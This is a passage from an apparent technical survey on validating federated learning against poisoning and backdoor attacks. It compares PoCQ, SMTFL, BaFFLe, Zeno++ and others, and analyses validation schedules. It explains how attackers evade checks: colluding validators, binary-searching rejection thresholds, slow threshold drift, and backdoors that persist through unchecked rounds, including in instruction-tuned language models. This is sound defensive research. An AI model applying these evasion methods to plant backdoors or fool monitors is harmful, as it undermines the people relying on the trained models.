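### Publishing evidence for each vote

Another option is to require validators to provide evidence for their reports. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a system without a central server, in which clients record their votes and the supporting evidence on a blockchain.

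1. After training, each client publishes a hash of its update (a short fingerprint that commits the client to that update) and the length of the change to each of the model's weight matrices.
2. Once everyone has committed, the client sends the update itself to four to six validators. The previous block on the chain determines who they are, so clients can't choose their own.
3. Each validator compares the update with the others it holds, including its own, and publishes its vote with the measurements behind it.
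4. The clients weight the votes by the validators' reputations and average the updates that receive more than half of the total weight.

The validator makes two measurements. For the first, it divides the length of each matrix's change by the median length for the other updates. The model in the experiments had four matrices, and an update failed if at least two of these ratios were above 2.5 or below 0.1. If the medians are 2, 4, 3 and 1, an update with lengths of 6, 5, 9 and 1 has ratios of 3, 1.25, 3 and 1, so it fails. The second is the cosine similarity between the update and the median of the others, and this similarity must be at least −0.1.

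Neither measurement uses validation data, so there are no labels to falsify. But PoCQ also uses no evidence from outside the updates, so even a very harmful update can pass if it resembles the others. The table shows how often PoCQ excluded updates on non-IID tissue images when 4 of 20 clients were malicious.

| Attack | Poisoned updates excluded | Honest updates excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93% | 0.3% |
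| Reversed updates | 91% | 0% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 0.7% |
| A Little Is Enough | 0% | 0.1% |

The last attack's updates looked more typical than honest ones, with an average cosine similarity to the median of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. With only four attackers, the three subtle attacks lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, even under plain averaging.

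### Which false votes PoCQ can expose

Anyone can recompute the length ratios, because the lengths and the validators' assignments are public. Recomputing the cosine requires the updates themselves, which only the validators have. A client whose update was rejected can challenge the vote, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used. The system permanently removes any validator whose figures turn out to be false.

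Abed and colleagues tested this with validators that rejected every update regardless of what they measured. With three, six or nine such validators among the 20 clients, the system removed all of them and no honest clients. Accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%, close to the normal 77.6%. When the 20 clients included six such validators and four clients using Fang and colleagues' attack, the system removed the six validators but none of the four attackers, and it suspended four honest clients. That left ten active clients, four of them malicious, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

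These liars were easy to catch because their votes contradicted their own published measurements. Approving an accomplice's update is a better strategy for colluding validators, because only a client whose update was rejected can challenge a vote. If a validator invents a good cosine for an accomplice's reversed update, nobody can challenge it. Allowing any client to challenge approvals would fix this but expose more updates.

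Privacy is already weaker than in SLVR. Validators see whole updates from individual clients, and a challenge reveals several of them to everyone. A malicious client could submit a bad update and challenge its rejection to see other clients' updates, though it would lose some reputation.

Validation took each client 125 milliseconds per round, half as long as in the faster of two earlier blockchain systems. PoCQ, including signatures, added about 8% to the time of a training round.

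PoCQ relies on fewer than half of the clients being malicious, because it compares updates with a median. With 8 of 20 clients reversing their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%. With 10, it fell to 13.2%, and the system excluded 96% of honest updates. Random noise did less harm, even from 11 clients, because independent noise doesn't pull the median in one direction.

### Systems without individual reports

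*A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mazetto and Zarpelão, 2026) avoids false reports by having each client act on its own test results instead of reporting them. The server assigns clients to random groups, which may overlap, and builds one global model per group. Every client receives all the models, tests them on its own data, and continues training from the one with the highest F1 score. For predictions after training, each client runs all the group models and takes the most common answer.

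A client that misjudges the models mainly hurts itself. A hospital with unusual patients can also choose the model that works best for those patients, even if every other hospital prefers a different one. The design needs no new trusted party, but the server must still form the groups at random and combine the updates correctly.

Malicious clients can still poison the models of their own groups. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, a group of three has no malicious member 51% of the time, and a group of five 33%. Larger groups are therefore more likely to be poisoned, but smaller ones give their members less privacy. In a group of two, each client can recover its partner's contribution by subtracting its own from the group's model. Mazetto and Zarpelão report that the method mitigates poisoning on digits and smartphone movement data, but they expect clients to avoid poisoned models because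 those models perform worse. A well-made backdoor doesn't noticeably reduce performance, so an honest client may pick a backdoored model and would then pass the backdoor on in its next update.

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts clients into groups of three and scores each group's members together. One member splits its update into two parts to mask the others' updates, and the server sees only the sum of the group's updates. If the global model gets noticeably worse, all three members lose a point, and if it improves noticeably, they gain one. The server forms new groups each round and expels clients whose score falls too low. When a quarter of the 150 clients were malicious, the method identified at least 95% of the malicious ones. At the recommended threshold, it wrongly expelled fewer than 5% of honest clients.

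SMTFL relies partly on an argument that rational clients won't collude. To uncover one member's update, the other two would have to work with the server, and one of them would then risk exposing its own update. That risk may deter honest but curious clients, but it won't deter an attacker who sends made-up updates, which reveal nothing about its data. The paper acknowledges that such clients may collude willingly. It also doesn't specify whose data the server uses to measure the global model's performance. If clients supply the data, false data are a problem here too, and if the server supplies them, SMTFL needs the clean dataset it was meant to avoid.

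### Identity checks, reputation and rewards

Expelling a dishonest validator only helps if it can't return under another name. PoCQ identifies each client by a cryptographic key, which prevents one client from voting as another. But anyone can generate thousands of keys, so an authority that the clients trust has to decide which keys belong to real participants. An open system without a membership list could use trusted hardware to admit only one client per processor, which would force an attacker to obtain a separate machine for every Sybil. CrowdGuard checks that enclaves are genuine, but its experiments don't test using this check to limit Sybils.

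PoCQ also gives every client a reputation, which starts at 0.5. After a few warm-up rounds, PoCQ multiplies each client's reputation by 0.9 every round, then adds 0.1 if the other clients accepted its update or subtracts 0.1 if they rejected it. Three rejections in a row lower a new client's reputation from 0.5 to 0.35, then 0.215, then 0.094. PoCQ suspends a client for five rounds when its reputation falls below 0.1, and doubles the suspension each time this happens again. Over the five poisoning attacks on non-IID data, it suspended 8 of 20 malicious clients and 4 of 80 honest ones.

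This reputation measures whether a client's own updates are acceptable, not whether its votes are truthful, so a client that trains honestly but lies as a validator keeps its full voting weight until someone proves the lie.

It is difficult to reward truthful reports directly when the data are private, because nobody knows what the correct report should be. A system could pay validators for agreeing with the majority, but colluding validators can coordinate their reports in advance. The only hospital that sees a certain disease would also lose the payment if it correctly reported that a new model no longer recognises that disease.

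## When and how often to validate

A server can validate in every round, start only once the model has stabilised, validate some rounds at random or at fixed intervals, or run a full test only when a check that needs less computation finds a possible problem. The last three schedules save computation or avoid false rejections, but they leave some rounds unvalidated.

The consequences of skipping validation in a round depend on what the server tests. If it tests individual updates, as Zeno does, it has to do so before combining them. It can't simply subtract a bad update afterwards, because clients have already trained further from the resulting model. The server can test the global model later and, if the damage is still there, return to an earlier version, provided it kept one.

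### What happens in unchecked rounds

If the server tests the updates in each round with probability 0.1 and the test never makes a mistake, an attack that lasts n rounds goes undetected with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Length of attack | Chance of escaping every test |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 90% |
| 10 rounds | 35% |
| 30 rounds | 4% |

Despite the last figure, on average 27 of the 30 poisoned updates still enter the model, because a test removes only the update it catches. If the server expels a client the first time it catches a poisoned update, the client still gets about nine through on average, and an attacker with many Sybils can then replace it with another. A model-replacement attack needs only one poisoned update to succeed. The server should therefore test updates in every round if it has the resources.

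The server can test the global model less often if the damage lasts. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured how long a backdoor keeps working on more than half of the attacked inputs after the attacker has left. In a next-word prediction task, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and theirs lasted 67. If the server checks every 50 rounds and the attacker stops at a random time, a check has a 22% chance of falling within the ordinary backdoor's 11 rounds but will always fall within the 67. The damage that infrequent checks miss is therefore mostly damage that fades on its own, although people may use the faulty model in the meantime. Even a check made while the backdoor is still working will catch it only if the test can detect that backdoor.

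An attacker who knows a fixed schedule can attack just after a check. Random checks prevent this but take longer to find lasting damage. If the server checks every ten rounds, the next check comes an average of 4.5 rounds after damage done in a random round, compared with nine if it checks each round with probability 0.1. A compromise is to check one randomly chosen round in every block of ten, so that consecutive checks are never more than 19 rounds apart.

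Infrequent checks also lose more training when a check fails. A server that checks every T rounds may have to discard T rounds of training. Suppose one round in every 100 contains an attack that the next check always detects. A server that checks every round loses 1% of its training, and one that checks every ten rounds loses 10%. A server that checks every 100 rounds makes no progress, because every check fails. It can reduce the loss by storing the model from each round and searching for the first bad one, but it must still discard that model and all later ones.

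### When most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of 1,000 rounds contain an attack, and the server checks every round with a test that catches all ten but wrongly rejects 3% of clean models, roughly the false-rejection rate of BaFFLe's client votes on CIFAR-10 with a window of 20. The test raises about 30 false alarms in the 990 clean rounds, so only about a quarter of the roughly 40 alarms are real. If the server instead checks a random tenth of the rounds, it gets fewer real alarms and fewer false ones, and still only about a quarter are real.

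A second test with different validators would help rule out false alarms. If its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only about one false alarm would remain after both, and 10 of the 11 confirmed alarms would be real. The mistakes are probably not fully independent, since an unusual but honest model may look suspicious to both groups.

The response to an alarm should also allow for false alarms. Abed and colleagues suspend clients on statistical evidence instead of removing them, because permanently removing an honest client also loses its data.

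### Waiting until the model has stabilised

Early in training, honest updates also cause the sudden changes in errors that BaFFLe's voters look for, so validating then could lead to false rejections and slow convergence. Andreina and colleagues therefore propose starting validation later, assuming that backdoors planted earlier will disappear.

In most of the paper's experiments, the model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was more than 90% accurate. The defence started after another 20 rounds, which were used to collect a history of models, and the attacker struck in rounds 30, 35 and 40 of the experiment. A separate experiment covered the first 800 rounds of training from scratch. The attacker planted backdoors in rounds 100 and 300, before the defence was active. The paper gives both round 500 and round 530 as the start of the defence, and both ten and twelve as the number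 of later attacks.

The two early backdoors faded sharply within a round on CIFAR-10 and more slowly on the handwriting data. Once active, BaFFLe missed only one of the later attacks, on the handwriting data. But Andreina and colleagues don't give a false-rejection rate for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether starting around round 500 avoids the false rejections that waiting was meant to prevent.

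The length of the look-back window also limits how soon validation can start. With a window of 20, validators need 21 accepted models before they can judge a new one. A longer window can also make attacks harder to detect. With a window of 30, the clients' votes missed 60%, 40% and 20% of the attacks on the three divisions of CIFAR-10, compared with at most 10% for the shorter windows. Andreina and colleagues suggest that a long history contains many small outliers, which make a new one look less unusual.

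Checking only every tenth round would require retuning this test. If validators received the latest 21 consecutive models, a backdoor planted five rounds earlier would already be part of the history they treat as normal. If they instead received the models from the last 21 checks, the history would cover 200 rounds. Each comparison would then include ten rounds of ordinary learning, which could hide the attack.

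The history also takes up most of the communication. Each model in the experiments is about 10 megabytes, so a selected client downloads about 200 megabytes, or 20 if the server compresses the models. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, a client takes part about twice in 20 rounds. It can reuse models it already has, so it downloads at most 40 megabytes of compressed models over those rounds. With 3,550 clients, it takes part about once in 355 rounds and has to download the whole history nearly every time.

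BaFFLe's clients vote on the previous model and train from it in the same round, so a vote against the model probably makes their new updates useless too. A rejection would then waste two rounds of work even when the server validates every round.

### Whether early poisoning really fades

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* also found that backdoors planted in a word-prediction model during the first rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted near convergence lasted a long time. Early in training, clients learn the same common patterns, and their combined update is large enough to overwrite the backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect quirks in their own data and cancel out. The paper warns that early attacks can still do harm, since a client may start using a model before it has converged.

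Experiments with swapped labels show a similar pattern. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), malicious clients took part either only before round 75 or only from round 75 on. The model usually recovered from the early attack, though in rare cases it converged 50 to 100 rounds late. The damage to the final model depended mainly on how many malicious clients the server had picked in the last few rounds. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found that poisoning the last 60 of 200 rounds harmed the final model more than poisoning the first 120. A provider that validates only occasionally should therefore at least check the last rounds and test the model before releasing it.

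Attackers who take part in many early rounds can do damage that lasts after they leave. The attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) simulates how honest clients will change the model over the next few rounds and chooses an update that should survive those changes. The attacker took part in 100 random rounds among the first 500 and then left, while training continued to round 2,000. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the backdoor's average success rate after the last attack was 74%, compared with 48% for an older method. On word prediction, where the attacker took part in 50 rounds, the rates were 31% and 11%. The server's only defence was a limit on the size of updates, and the paper reports that Krum and the median can stop the attack.

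*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) used a stronger defence called FLAME, which filters updates, limits their size and adds noise. Malicious clients took part for the first 400 rounds. Their backdoor then kept working for more than 1,000 rounds of honest training, while two older backdoors gradually faded.

These results don't contradict BaFFLe's, because Andreina and colleagues planted only two isolated backdoors before the defence started. But they show that early poisoning may not fade when an attacker has hundreds of unchecked rounds. BaFFLe would be unlikely to detect such a backdoor later, because it checks for changes between models, and a backdoor already present in every model in the history causes no change.

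Testing that starts late has the same weakness. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) describes how the trace of a backdoor in clients' updates grows, peaks and then fades. Once the model has learned the backdoor, training on poisoned examples hardly changes the model, so updates from affected clients look like clean ones. A server that starts testing at that point may find nothing suspicious even though the backdoor works.

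### Reusing an old validation gradient

Few researchers seem to have directly studied how often to validate. In the closest experiment, which used Zeno++, Xie and colleagues varied how long the server reuses one calculation on its clean data.

Zeno++ is designed for asynchronous training, in which the server updates the model whenever a client's gradient arrives. It therefore can't rank the gradients of a round as Zeno does. It could measure the loss before and after a trial step for each gradient, but Xie and colleagues considered this too slow.

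1. The server computes the gradient v of the loss on a random sample of its clean data and stores it.
2. When a client's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v. Call the result g.
3. It accepts g if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε, and then moves the parameters from w to w − γg.
4. It replaces v with a newly computed gradient when it has time, or after every k accepted gradients.

The first term estimates how much the step would lower the loss. The constants γ and ρ are the learning rate and size penalty from Zeno, and ε is a small tolerance. Since g and v have the same length, the condition is that their cosine similarity is at least ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖², which is much like FLTrust's comparison.

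With the experimental values (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1), the minimum is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². It is zero when ‖v‖² is 5 and −0.08 when ‖v‖² is 1. If ‖v‖² fell below about 0.1, even a fully reversed gradient would pass, although rescaling would make it short.

An old v is less accurate because the model has moved since the server computed it. If V₁ is the largest possible squared length of a gradient, L limits the curvature of the loss, and γ is the learning rate, then after k steps the squared error from this movement is at most L²k²γ²V₁. Doubling k quadruples this bound, and halving γ cuts it to a quarter.

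The convergence theorem that Xie and colleagues derive from this calculation has a gap. It requires ρ to be at least α√γ for a constant α, and its guarantee improves as training gets longer and γ gets smaller. But a gradient can pass the test only if ρ is at most γ(1 + ε/‖v‖²). γ shrinks faster than √γ, so eventually the server would have to reject every gradient.

The Zeno++ experiments used CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 2,500 clean images on the server. The server computed v from 128 images and replaced it after every ten accepted gradients, so it processed 12.8 images per step on average, a tenth of a client's work. When four clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten, training was only slightly slower than without an attack. With eight such clients, Zeno++ made reasonable progress, while training without a defence failed. However, the server rejected about half of the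 honest gradients.

Larger values of k slowed convergence. The comparison did not measure how many malicious gradients got through, so it provides little evidence about how infrequent validation can be before attacks succeed.

### Full tests only after an alarm

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lightweight check in every round and a stricter one only when the first finds something suspicious. The first check computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and two references, the last global model and the client's own earlier model. If any similarity is below a threshold, the server measures the distance between every client's model and the last global model. It then removes the client models whose distance exceeds the average by more than λ standard deviations. Neither check uses clean data, but a server could run a validation test on the same schedule.

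The lightweight check saves work and also helps avoid removing honest updates when nobody is attacking. Han and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in most experiments, which puts the limit half a standard deviation above the average distance. If the distances follow a normal distribution and there is no attack, 31% of honest clients exceed that limit, so a false alarm with ten clients would remove about three honest updates. When 40% of clients send extreme models, the outliers raise both the average and the standard deviation, which helps honest clients pass.

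With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the quick check was right at least 93% of the time. Accuracy stayed close to normal when the researchers varied the number of attacked rounds from 10 to 100. But the attacks were fairly crude, including random and all-zero models, and the cosine similarity of whole models is probably too coarse to detect subtler ones. If the global model has length 10 and an update has length 1, the client's new model has a similarity above 0.99 to the old one, whichever way the update points. The update would need a length of almost 9 to bring the similarity below 0.5.

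An alarm based on accuracy can also miss subtle attacks. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), under plain averaging, continuous backdoor attacks lowered accuracy on clean examples by a mean of 7.5%, while intermittent attacks, which occurred in only some rounds, lowered it by 1.7%. An alarm that required a 5% drop would usually miss the intermittent attacks, although their backdoors reached an average peak success rate of 57%.

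In the earlier example of 1,000 rounds, suppose a lightweight check flags 60% of the attacked rounds and 5% of the clean ones, and the server runs the full test only on flagged rounds. It then runs the full test about 56 times. If the two tests make independent mistakes, the server catches six of the ten attacks and wrongly rejects one or two clean models. About 80% of its rejections are then correct, up from a quarter, but the other four attacks succeed.

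A server could also run more tests when few clients take part, without inspecting their updates first. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) found that when participation was sparse and 15% of clients were malicious, more than 21% of rounds could violate the assumptions behind robust combination rules.

Attackers can also adapt to the alarm. Every client receives the global model, so a malicious client can check how similar its update is to that model before sending it. To counter this, Han and colleagues replace the old global model with a reference that the server builds from the current round's updates using Multi-Krum. The alarm then depends on an honest majority in that round.

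### Slow drift and repeated tests

A defence that learns what is normal from past rounds can come to treat poisoned models as normal. With a window of 20, a BaFFLe validator's threshold is the average outlier factor of the last five accepted models. If the server accepts a slightly poisoned model, that model affects how validators judge later ones.

Suppose the server uses a simpler rule and accepts a change in the error rate if it is at most 1.2 times the average of the last five accepted changes. An attacker who always causes the largest allowed change could double the size of the accepted changes in ten rounds and make them more than 20 times as large in 50. The attacker would need to take part in most rounds, because honest rounds would pull the average back down. If 10% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, 65% of rounds include at least one malicious client.

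Also comparing each new model with a much older one could expose the drift, since many small changes would add up. But honest training also changes a model over time, so this comparison would need a looser limit. The old model must also predate the attack, which is hard to ensure if validation started late.

Repeated tests on the same data give an attacker another advantage. Clients receive the next global model, so a malicious client can often tell whether the server accepted its update. Suppose the client can vary the strength of its attack between 0 and 1, and the test rejects anything above an unknown limit. The client can find that limit to within 0.01 in seven attempts by halving the remaining range after each result.

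An attacker can also benefit from sampling error. In the earlier case with 100 clean examples, an update that lowered accuracy by one point looked harmless about four times in ten. If an attacker tries five different updates of this kind and their results are independent, at least one will pass 92% of the time. That update will probably keep passing if the server reuses the same 100 examples, but if the server draws new ones for each check, the update would pass five checks in a row only 1% of the time.

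With thousands of clients, choosing new validators at random for each check provides new data every time. In a consortium of ten banks that all validate every model, the data change only as fast as the banks' records. More frequent checks therefore also give an attacker more chances to learn what validation on those ten datasets fails to detect.
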